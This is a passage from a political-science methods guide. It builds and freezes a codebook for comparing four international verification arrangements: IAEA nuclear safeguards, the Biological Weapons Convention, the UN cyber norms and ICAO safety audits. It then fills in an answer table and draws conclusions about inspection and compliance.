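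Question 8 is the hardest to answer. Lebow and Stein set aside the similar question of what would have happened if a state had not practised deterrence vigorously, which they said was beyond the scope of their analysis. The running example keeps it because a researcher using question 7 alone would credit an arrangement with restraint that states would have shown anyway. President Nixon, for instance, renounced American germ weapons in 1969, three years before states signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The possible answers are "much the same", "somewhat worse", "much worse" and "cannot tell". For any answer other than "cannot tell", the researcher must cite how states behaved before the arrangement began, how comparable states outside it behaved, or what officials said in private about their reasons. Even with this evidence, the answer will usually be the least certain in its row.

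### Three bad questions rewritten

The first bad question, "How often did inspectors measure the plutonium at each reactor?", applies only to the nuclear case. The researcher would have to write "not applicable" for the other three, which leaves her nothing to compare. She wants to know how closely somebody checked, so the general version is question 3, "What checks did the rules provide, and who carried them out?" The frequency of plutonium measurements then becomes evidence for the nuclear answer.

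The next question, "How did weak enforcement undermine the rules?", assumes that enforcement was weak, that states broke the rules, and that the first caused the second. It doesn't fit a case with strong enforcement and widespread cheating. Asking separately what happened when a party was caught (the second half of question 6) and whether parties kept the rules (question 7) avoids these assumptions. Researchers can then look for a connection between the two in the finished table and through closer study of the individual cases.

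The last question, "Were states subject to inspection?", mixes rules on paper with rules in use. One researcher would read the treaty, another would look for inspectors' reports, and they could give opposite answers without either making a mistake. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, traces the distinction to the American legal scholar Roscoe Pound, who in 1910 contrasted "law-in-books" with "law-in-action". According to Cole, formal law may more or less match what people do, may do so only in combination with social norms, or may bear no evident relation to it.

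His example of American Prohibition (1920–1933) shows how much an answer can depend on how the question is read. The Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcohol, and compliance was high at first, but illegal markets soon appeared and drinking rose back towards its earlier level. The answer to "Was selling alcohol forbidden in 1930?" is clearly yes if the question is about the law, but much more doubtful if it is about what happened in practice.

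Formal rules still matter, and Cole objects to treating them as if they had no effect. *Concluding thoughts* makes the same objection and recommends the term "working rules", which the political economist Elinor Ostrom defined as the rules that people would cite to justify their actions to one another. Her definition is useful for the cyber norms, which are voluntary and which no court enforces. If a government accused of an attack responds by citing the norms, they have some force in practice.

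The repaired question is again question 3, as long as the researcher uses different evidence for its two halves. She answers "what checks did the rules provide" from the text of the rules and "who carried them out" from records of practice, and "nobody" is a permitted answer. For the surprise inspections that any OPCW member may demand, the two answers would be "any site, on request" and "nobody".

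### Scoring rules for questions 3, 4 and 7

All three scoring rules depend on knowing when an arrangement began and which of its many rules matters most. Breitmeier and colleagues normally date an arrangement from the signing of its founding document. The running example uses the year when the rules or checks first applied, because signing alone does not start inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, therefore begins in 1975. All four arrangements are scored as of two dates: five years after each one's start, so that they are judged at the same age, and the end of 2025.

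| Arrangement | Start | First date | Central rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 1970 | 1975 | States without nuclear weapons must not divert nuclear material to make them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 1980 | No party may develop, produce or keep germ weapons |
| UN cyber norms | 2015 | 2020 | States should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure |
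| ICAO audits | 1999 | 2004 | States must supervise their airlines and airports to ICAO's standards |

For question 3, the researcher reads the rules as they stood on each date and lists every kind of check that they contain:

- *none*: the text provides no check
- *reports*: parties describe their own activities or answer one another's questions, but nobody has a right to visit
- *visits on demand*: outsiders may visit after somebody raises a suspicion
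- *routine visits*: outsiders visit regularly without needing a suspicion.

A right to complain to another body counts as a visit on demand only if that body must investigate. Beside each check she writes who had carried it out by that date: nobody, the parties themselves, other parties, or the staff of an international organisation.

For question 4, she takes the earliest breach of the central rule after the start date that is now established. A breach counts as established if the party admitted it, the arrangement's own body made a formal finding of it, or two sources with no shared interest document it. She then names whoever first obtained evidence that later held up, choosing among the arrangement's own checkers, another government, an insider, and an outside researcher or journalist. She counts the years from the beginning of the breach, or from the start date if the conduct was already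 under way, and gives a range if the records are vague. If no breach is established, she writes "none known" rather than "none".

In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that the Montreal Protocol had phased out, had been rising since about 2012, which pointed to new production. This example is from outside the four cases, but under the rule its answer would be "outside researchers, about six years". The recorded delay for any arrangement is probably too short, because it leaves out breaches that nobody has yet discovered.

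For question 7, the researcher first lists up to six leading parties, meaning those that question 1 identifies as most able to develop the technology and that the central rule binds. The second condition matters in the nuclear case, where states with and without nuclear weapons have different duties. She then picks one of these answers for each date:

- *kept*: no good evidence that any party was breaking the central rule
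- *broken at the margin*: some parties were breaking it, but no leading party and fewer than a quarter of all the parties it binds
- *broken by a leading party*: at least one leading party was breaking it, but fewer than a quarter of all the parties it binds
- *broken widely*: a quarter or more of the parties it binds were breaking it
- *cannot tell*: the records are too poor to support any of the above.

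She judges compliance at each date by today's evidence rather than by what governments believed at the time, because otherwise a well-hidden weapons programme would count as compliance. Separating leading parties from the rest also keeps one large programme from being masked by the compliance of a hundred small states that had no means of cheating.

The threshold of a quarter is a convention. Cole, writing about law in general, found no objective point at which a poorly enforced rule stops being a rule, and there is no natural line between marginal and widespread cheating either. Because the threshold is written down, a reader who prefers a tenth or a half can use that instead and see whether the answers change.

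### Piloting, freezing and starting again

Before answering the questions for all four cases, the researcher tries them on one or two. The OPCW is a convenient pilot because it belongs to the class but is not one of the final four, so she can revise the questions to fit it without fitting them to the study's results. An early draft of question 1 asks, "Which states could develop the technology?" The pilot shows that this is too narrow, because chemical companies make most of the relevant chemicals. In cyberspace, criminals and private firms also have dangerous skills, so the researcher changes "which states" to "who".

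A second pilot on ICAO, the case least like the rest, shows that the first version of question 4, "How long did the cheating go undetected?", assumed that violations were deliberate and hidden. A government that cannot afford enough safety inspectors is breaking a rule, but it is hardly cheating, and its failings may be well known. "When a rule was broken, who found out, and how long after?" covers both neglect and deceit. Piloting may also show that the available sources don't answer a question, since even an excellent history may leave out what a later researcher needs to know.

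Once the pilots are done, the researcher freezes the questions, categories and scoring rules, and saves a dated copy. Otherwise she could change a category, perhaps without noticing, so that the third case fits a pattern she had begun to see in the first two. Freezing the rules also meets Huth and Russett's requirement that the rules be independent of the outcomes, at least for outcomes she didn't already know.

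If a frozen question turns out to be wrong, the researcher has to change it and return to the cases already answered. Suppose that, after finishing two cases, she decides to divide routine visits into announced and unannounced ones. "Routine visits" in the first two rows could now mean either, and she has to check the original records to find out which. If she leaves those rows alone, the column will contain answers to two different questions.

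Merging categories takes much less work than splitting them. In the replication file *The International Regimes Database*, researchers reduced five grades of compliance to four by combining the two lowest, and treated all other values as missing. They could do this without reopening any cases. Starting with slightly too many categories is therefore safer than starting with too few.

Larger projects need more formal preparation. According to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* page, 46 experts coded 23 environmental arrangements. Breitmeier and colleagues asked each coder to agree beforehand with the database team on the problem the arrangement addressed, its boundaries, start date and important actors. The questionnaire also had fields for uncertainty and comments. Both are worth copying in a table of 32 cells, because without them a confident answer and a guess look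 the same.

George and Bennett want researchers to tell readers how their rules for collecting data changed during a study, so the dated copy and a short list of changes belong with the published table. The *Data Files* for Continent of International Law, a project on the design of international agreements, include the full list of questions, a glossary with definitions and examples, and written justifications for selected answers. With material like that, a second reader can answer the same questions independently, as Lebow and Stein's students did for their cases, and the two readers can trace any disagreement to a particular rule.

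## Answering the questions for one nuclear, one biotechnology, one cyber and one aviation case

Once the questions are fixed, the researcher fills in the answer table one cell at a time. For each cell she keeps a short file with the answer, the documents or testimony behind it, and any rival account she could not rule out. She rates her confidence as high if an admission or an original document supports the answer and no well-informed person disputes it, medium if the main facts are clear but the answer depends on a disputed reading or on sources that share an interest, and low if she is mostly inferring. She may also write "unknown".

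### From a chronology to an answer

George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, call the first step "soaking and poking", in which the researcher reads the most accessible literature and interviews on a case until she can write a chronology of it. The chronology below covers Iran and nuclear safeguards. Its early entries come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), and most of the later ones come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

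| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1974 | Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA enters into force |
| 1991 | Iran imports 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds and does not report them |
| August 2002 | An exiled opposition group names secret sites at Natanz and Arak |
| February 2003 | Iran shows the IAEA two enrichment plants at Natanz and acknowledges the 1991 imports |
| 2006 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the UN Security Council, which later imposes sanctions |
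| 2015 | A nuclear deal suspends the sanctions |
| 12 June 2025 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel starts bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the United States follows on 22 June, and inspections stop |
| Later in 2025 | The Security Council's sanctions return |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again |
| 9 September 2026 | The board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |

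One question for the nuclear case is who discovered that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, and how long it took. The usual answer is that an opposition group did, in 2002. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies for AI governance, that the group exposed the programme and inspectors then found violations.

The IAEA's report of June 2003 suggests that the agency found the breach itself, about twelve years late. Most of the failures the IAEA listed concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991, which the agency learned of by repeatedly asking the supplier country until it confirmed the sale. Iran did not have to declare the heavy-water plant at Arak, and its deadline for sending design information on the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz had not passed when the group spoke in August 2002. That information was due no later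 than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the plant was due to start in June 2003.

Accounts of how the group knew also conflict. Its spokesman, Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, credited research by one of the group's committees and supporters inside Iran. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, many people believe that Israeli intelligence gave the group the evidence. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, add that the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA nearly three months before the press conference, and that several member states had raised suspicions since the early 1990s. Inspectors could not follow up these suspicions without Iranian permission to visit the sites. The researcher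 cannot settle which account is right, but she can write "opposition group" for who made the sites public and "IAEA, using the supplier's records" for who established the breach. She can mark both as medium confidence, since the supplier might not have answered without the publicity.

The order of events also matters for establishing causes. The Arms Control Association dates the board's finding that Iran was in non-compliance to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The board adopted that finding on 12 June 2025, and it concerned undeclared material and activities since 2019, according to the IAEA, which quotes it. A second resolution, in June 2026, told Iran to account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Arms Control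 Association may have merged the two. The order is also politically important because an Iranian spokesman insisted that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The finding came the day before the first attack, though the attacks do explain why inspectors are now shut out.

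### Historians, documents and the purposes behind them

Few researchers can read the archives for four cases, so most rely on historians. George and Bennett warn against relying on a single history, however authoritative it seems, because competent historians often disagree. They cite the political scientist Ian Lustick, who argued that a researcher who reads too narrow a set of histories may overstate how well a favoured theory performs. The remedy is to identify where the historians disagree and turn each disagreement into a rival hypothesis. For his later work on escalation, Richard Smoke, George's co-author on deterrence, asked several historians which accounts of each case were best, then revised his first drafts after eight historians reviewed them. A researcher on AI governance could do the same with a retired inspector and a historian of Soviet science.

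Original documents have weaknesses too. George and Bennett recommend asking who was speaking to whom, for what purpose and under what circumstances. They report that a scholar who spent a year in a national security office saw staff deliberately distort the classified record of important decisions. Governments also choose what to release. Boris Yeltsin's government published Soviet papers on the invasion of Afghanistan to embarrass the Communist Party while the party was on trial, but published nothing comparable on its war in Chechnya. Newspapers from the period are a useful check. Bennett read newspapers from 1929 and found reason to doubt the common claim that investors before the crash typically put up only 10 per cent of the price of their shares, because most reports put the figure at 40 to 50 per cent or more.

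If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, George and Bennett would keep both in the analysis. They also treat every explanation of a case as provisional, since an archive may open later and provide new evidence.

### Comparing two readers

A scoring rule is only useful if different people apply it the same way. To check this, a second reader answers the same questions from the same sources without seeing the first reader's answers. Suppose readers A and B each answer 20 yes-or-no questions. A says yes 12 times and B 10 times, and they give the same answer to 16 of the 20.

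| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A: no | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Agreement of 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, sounds good, but two people tossing coins would also agree half the time. Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960. A says yes 60 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, so if their answers were unrelated both would say yes on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the questions. Both would say no on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. That makes 50 per cent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

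κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If both readers say yes 18 times out of 20, chance alone would give 82 per cent agreement, so the same 80 per cent agreement gives a slightly negative kappa. Under a widely used convention, 0.6 is "moderate", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. With a table of 32 cells, most with several possible answers, kappa will be too imprecise to report to two decimal places. The list of disagreements is more useful, and the four in the example would be worth discussing at length.

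Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, for example because they read the same history. The risk is greater when the second reader is a language model, which has probably read most of the published histories and knows how the cases ended. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even with the best models, hypothesis tests on the resulting labels led to a wrong conclusion about one time in three. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) found that models tended to follow the everyday meaning of a category's name instead of the written definition. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the error rates are probably out of date. A researcher can still check a model the same way as a human reader, by answering a sample of cells by hand first and then comparing.

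When a different specialist writes up each case, agreement also depends on how firmly the organiser runs the study. George and Bennett note that established scholars with their own views are especially hard to coordinate, and the contributors to Dahl's 1966 volume on political opposition were such scholars. Sidney Verba, reviewing the volume in 1967, remarked that specialists "are hard to discipline" and that an editor who wants people of that stature must let them go their own way. Krepon and Caldwell avoided this problem in their volume on arms control ratification by supervising it closely. They revised their guidelines when necessary and then held the contributors to the new version.

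A team working on the four arrangements could assign each member one case, then have each member answer one question across all four. The case specialist knows where the evidence is, and the person comparing the cases notices when "routine visits" means different things in two files.

### Nuclear: IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, five states had tested nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were members from the start, and France and China joined in 1992. Canada and Sweden, which could have built a bomb, were also early members, and West Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland had ratified by 1977. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined (question 1). The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, submitting identical drafts in 1967. The industrial states without nuclear weapons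 influenced the inspection rules later, in the talks on a model safeguards agreement, where they limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. Stronger inspection powers require each state's consent (question 2).

The answer to question 3 at both dates is routine visits by IAEA staff. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But inspections of declared material cannot reveal what a state has hidden. States may also sign an Additional Protocol to the basic agreement, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024 had such a protocol. It could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only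 75 of the 182.

For question 4, the researcher needs the earliest established breach of the central rule, the ban on diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2003 the IAEA established that Iran had failed to report material and facilities, and that November it accused Iran of a "policy of concealment", according to Dawn's *Tehran guilty of N-failures* (2003). Iran does not qualify, however, because the IAEA has not found that it put the material into a bomb. Iraq broke the rule by secretly enriching uranium for weapons from about 1982, partly at Tuwaitha, a complex where inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, a defector described the programme to American officials. Inspectors, by then authorised by the Security Council to go anywhere, photographed the equipment on lorries as Iraqi staff tried to move it. The answer is "an insider, about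 nine years", with medium confidence because American intelligence had other clues at about the same time.

A state that joined the treaty gained access to civilian nuclear technology. One that stayed out lost little at first, but in 1992 the main exporters agreed to sell nuclear equipment only to states that accepted safeguards on all their material (question 5). A state that cheated could get the bomb (question 6). The consequences of detection varied widely. Iraq had to give up its programme under UN supervision. Iran faced years of sanctions. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

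For 1975, the answer to question 7 is "kept". South Korea was working secretly towards a bomb when it ratified that April, but there is no good evidence that it or any other party had diverted material by then. For 2025, the answer is "cannot tell", because of Iran. Before the first Israeli attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. Iran declared a September agreement to resume inspections terminated in November, and inspectors did not return to the bombed sites that year. The agency has since lost track of the stockpile's size and location.

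Iran told the IAEA that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no current technical or safety reason kept inspectors out. The board then voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, although Russia and China can veto any action there. By November inspectors had still seen only the Bushehr power station, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. These events fall after the second date, but they confirm that the doubt in the 2025 cell was justified. A second reader who treated the board's finding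 as proof of a breach would write "broken at the margin", because Iran is one of more than 180 states bound by the rule.

The answer to question 8 is "somewhat worse", with low confidence. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb in the 1970s, and nine have it now. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all built weapons outside the treaty, but they may have stayed out because they wanted to build them. Argentina and Brazil also stayed out for decades and built none. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany probably prevented much of the spread.

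### Biotechnology: the Biological Weapons Convention

By 1975 any state with a modern vaccine or fermentation industry could have made germ weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were founding members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and France and China joined in 1984 (question 1). Britain had proposed a treaty that would let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint text in 1971 without that provision, and either could have stopped the treaty (question 2).

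Members may question one another, and any member may complain to the Security Council. The Council may decline to investigate, so the scoring rule does not count this as a visit on demand, and the answer to question 3 is "reports". In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Since 1987 members have also been expected to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories, and in recent years roughly half have done so. In 2022 Russia became the first member to complain to the Council, alleging an American weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States had rejected a proposed verification system because it feared exposing proprietary information.

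The answer to question 4 is the Soviet programme. In about 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but did secret weapons research for the armed forces. Its laboratories and factories worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American officials visited four sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir as Ken Alibek.

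Defectors have reasons to make their stories dramatic, but other evidence supports the main claim, including papers from the Soviet debates kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. By George and Bennett's test, his admission was also self-serving, because it blamed the Soviet system even though he had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the anthrax outbreak.

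The delay is harder to determine. Counting from 1975, the programme went undetected for about 14 years if Pasechnik was the first to supply good evidence. But the American suspicion about Sverdlovsk in 1980 proved right. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team there in 1992 that found the victims had mostly lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Careful readers could therefore answer either "another government, five years" or "an insider, 14 years". The table uses the second answer because the Americans in 1980 had evidence of an outbreak but not of the weapons work behind it. The file also records the first answer, and the confidence mark is medium.

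Countries that joined the Biological Weapons Convention were promised scientific cooperation, and those that stayed out lost almost nothing, as no country restricted trade with them (question 5). A member that cheated could gain a weapon that its rivals had given up. When Britain and the United States learned of the Soviet biological weapons programme, they raised it privately, and the Soviet Union faced no formal penalty. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits petered out within a few years and Russia never opened its military laboratories (question 6).

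Question 7 is easy to answer for 1980 ("broken by a leading party"), but the answer for 2025 is "cannot tell". The United States has formally judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but one government's judgement does not meet the standard of two sources with no shared interest.

The answer to question 8 is "much the same", again with low confidence. Nixon had already given up American germ weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said in private that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons and so had no use for germs of its own. The Soviet Union, which most wanted such weapons, expanded its work after signing. But the treaty may have kept other countries from ever starting a program, which would leave no evidence.

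### Cyber: the UN norms of 2015

In 2015, dozens of governments could damage foreign computer networks, as could criminal groups and some private firms. That July, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel, agreed on eleven norms. They worked by consensus, so each could block the text. In December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, calling on all member states to be guided by the result (questions 1 and 2). A later group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, which shows that members could block a text in practice.

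The norms provide no checks, so the answer to question 3 for 2020 is "none". One could argue for "reports", because the General Assembly invited governments each year to report on their information security efforts. By 2025 some states had completed a voluntary survey on how they apply the norms, so the answer for that date is "reports, by some of the parties". Nobody at the UN investigates attacks or decides who was responsible.

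On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. The Ukrainian security service blamed Russia within days. In January private security researchers linked the malware to a group they called Sandworm. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility. The answer to question 4 is "the victim's government and outside researchers, within weeks". The confidence mark is medium because the attribution to Russia comes mostly from governments hostile to it, though the technical evidence has held up.

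Governments and companies have attributed later attacks in the same way. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and crippled shipping and drug companies. In May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for attacking the Viasat satellite network on the day it invaded Ukraine. The attack also cut remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. In October 2025 Chinese authorities accused the American National Security Agency of breaking into China's national time service. Since no neutral body examines such claims, a researcher has to weigh each accuser's interest.

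A government gained some standing by endorsing the norms but lost nothing by ignoring them (question 5). An attacker could do damage at little risk and deny it afterwards. When attackers were caught, individual governments or the European Union blamed them publicly, brought criminal charges that the accused could avoid by staying in their own country, and sanctioned named officers and units (question 6).

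Question 7 exposed a gap in the frozen rules. A cyber attack may last only an afternoon, whereas a weapons programme runs for years, so it makes little sense to ask whether a state was breaking the rule "at" the end of 2020. The researcher therefore reads each date as covering the five years up to it and records this on the list of changes. She rechecks the other three cases and finds that none of their answers change. Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid and NotPetya fall in the first period and Viasat in the second, so both answers are "broken by a leading party". Her confidence is medium because the norm forbids damaging infrastructure only where the attack is "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", and a state at war may claim that it had the right. That defence does not cover a blackout in 2015 or harm to companies far from Ukraine.

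The answer to question 8 is "much the same". States carried out such attacks before 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly used Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and similar attacks have continued. Confidence in this answer is low because a government that decided against an attack would not announce it.

### Aviation: ICAO's safety audits

Nearly every state had airlines or airports in 1999, and the audits covered all of ICAO's members, about 185 (question 1). The audits grew out of an American initiative. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. From 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checked whether foreign governments supervised the airlines that flew to the United States, and from 1994 it published the results. Many governments disliked being judged by one country. ICAO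 first offered assessments to states that asked for them, then in 1998 its Assembly made audits compulsory for all members from January 1999. No single state could have blocked the decision, and the threat of more American checks gave the others a strong reason to agree (question 2).

The answer to question 3 is "routine visits" at both dates. ICAO's own staff and experts on loan from national authorities make the visits, and by 2004 they had audited about 180 states. Since 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously, with governments filing information between visits. ICAO kept the first reports confidential and sent other governments only summaries. Today anyone can look up a state's percentage scores on ICAO's website in eight areas, such as licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. ICAO also posts a warning, called a "significant safety concern", when it finds that a state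 has let an operator fly without meeting minimum standards.

Question 4 fits awkwardly because the conduct was already under way in 1999. The FAA had been documenting it for years, and ICAO's auditors found more of it within months. Under the scoring rule, the answer is "another government, no delay".

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded ICAO, other states must recognise a country's certificates for aircraft and crew only if they meet the minimum standards. A state outside the system would struggle to fly abroad (question 5). A government saves money and spares its airlines trouble by skimping on inspectors, but the penalties for a poor audit result can be heavy. ICAO cannot fine anyone, so the penalties come from other governments, acting on their own or on ICAO's results (question 6). After an ICAO audit of Thailand in early 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines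 from adding flights. ICAO published a safety warning in June, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but Thailand did not recover the American rating until April 2025.

Almost no state meets every aviation standard, so question 7 gets "broken widely" at both dates. That category is too coarse to show that the average score across states rose from a little over 60 per cent in the early 2010s to nearly 70 per cent a decade later. To record this progress, a researcher would need to score the degree of compliance in all four cases.

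The answer to question 8 is "somewhat worse", with low confidence. Before 1999, ICAO assessed only governments that had volunteered. But the FAA was already pressing the states whose airlines served American cities, and flying had been getting safer for decades because of better aircraft and training. The mandatory audits probably made the most difference in countries that the FAA had no reason to visit.

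### The completed answer table

Each arrangement has its own column in the table so that the longer answers fit. The letter at the end of each answer shows confidence (H for high, M for medium and L for low).

| Question | IAEA safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention | UN cyber norms | ICAO audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could develop the technology, and who joined? | Five states had the bomb and several more could build one; most joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. H | Any state with modern microbiology; the main powers joined by 1984. M | Dozens of states, criminals and firms; all UN members endorsed the norms, and the rest could not join. M | Nearly every state; all ICAO members came under audit. H |
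| 2. Who wrote the rules, and who could block them? | The two superpowers wrote the treaty; other industrial states limited the inspections, and stronger checks need each state's consent. H | The two superpowers; either could block. H | Experts from 20 governments; any of them could block. H | ICAO's Assembly, under American pressure; no single state could block. M |
| 3. What checks did the rules provide, and who carried them out? | 1975: routine visits, IAEA staff. 2025: the same, but not at Iran's bombed sites. H | 1980: reports, the parties. 2025: reports, about half of the parties. H | 2020: none. 2025: reports, some of the parties. M | 2004 and 2025: routine visits, ICAO staff and experts on loan. H |
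| 4. Who found out about a breach, and how long after? | An insider, about 9 years (Iraq). M | An insider, about 14 years (Soviet Union). M | The victim's government and outside researchers, within weeks (Ukraine's power grid). M | Another government, no delay (weak oversight that the FAA had already documented). M |
| 5. What did a party gain by joining and lose by staying out? | Gained civilian technology; outsiders later lost nuclear imports. H | Gained little; outsiders lost almost nothing. M | Gained some standing; outsiders lost nothing. M | Gained recognition of its certificates; an outsider would struggle to fly abroad. H |
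| 6. What could a party gain by cheating, and what followed when one was caught? | The bomb; Iraq was disarmed, Iran faced sanctions and North Korea kept its weapons. H | A weapon that rivals had given up; private pressure and no formal penalty. M | Damage that it could deny; blame, charges and sanctions from individual governments. H | Savings on inspectors; a published score and, from some governments, limits on flights. H |
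| 7. Did parties keep the rules? | 1975: kept. M. 2025: cannot tell. M | 1980: broken by a leading party. H. 2025: cannot tell. M | 2020 and 2025: broken by a leading party. M | 2004 and 2025: broken widely. M |
| 8. What would probably have happened without the arrangement? | Somewhat worse. L | Much the same. L | Much the same. L | Somewhat worse. L |

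## Drawing conclusions from the completed table

The researcher reads the 32 answers row by row, because each column covers only one arrangement. She begins with question 7, the outcome to explain. For the end of 2025, the nuclear and germ-weapons answers are both "cannot tell". That leaves only two usable answers, so she relies on the first date, when the answer is "kept" only for nuclear safeguards.

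Question 8 is a weak choice of outcome, even though it splits the cases evenly, with nuclear safeguards and aviation audits on one side and the germ-weapons ban and the cyber norms on the other. All four answers have low confidence, and each is already a judgement about cause and effect. If she wrote "somewhat worse" for two arrangements partly because they had inspectors, she cannot use those answers as evidence that inspectors help.

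The answers to question 1 explain little, since most of the capable states joined all four arrangements. She draws four conditions from questions 3, 5 and 6 and codes each as yes or no.

| Arrangement | Routine visits? | Costly to stay out? | Costly to be caught? | Large gain from secret cheating? | Kept at first date? | Worse without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
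| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| UN cyber norms | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| ICAO audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table's short answers leave out some awkward facts. States that stayed out of the nuclear treaty faced few consequences before 1992, and North Korea was caught breaking it but kept its weapons.

The answers for the first three conditions match in every row. Because these conditions vary together, comparing the cases cannot separate their effects, a problem called confounding. Inspectors may have restrained states, or the fear of losing nuclear imports and landing rights may have done so, or both. The conditions probably overlap because exporters of nuclear equipment and governments with busy airports had something other states wanted, so they could both demand inspection and punish a refusal. Nobody had similar leverage over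 germ weapons or computer attacks.

Aviation is also the only case without a large gain from secret cheating, so any apparent benefit of the audits may come more from governments' shared interest in safe aircraft than from the auditors. It is therefore important to compare the results with and without the ICAO row. Without aviation, routine visits match compliance in all three remaining cases, which all deal with deliberate harm. With aviation, the pattern no longer holds, because ICAO's auditors visited regularly and governments still fell short.

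### Mill's methods and where they fail

Mill set out the reasoning behind the least similar and most similar designs in *A System of Logic* (1843). With the method of agreement, researchers look for the one circumstance that cases with the same outcome share, and with the method of difference, they look for the one circumstance that differs between two otherwise identical cases with different outcomes.

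The germ-weapons ban and the cyber norms had the same outcome, because a leading party violated each of them. They share four circumstances in the table: no routine visits, no penalty for staying out, no severe penalty for getting caught, and a large gain from cheating. Both violators were also governments in Moscow, which the standard questions do not cover. The method of agreement needs a single shared circumstance, so it cannot identify a cause here.

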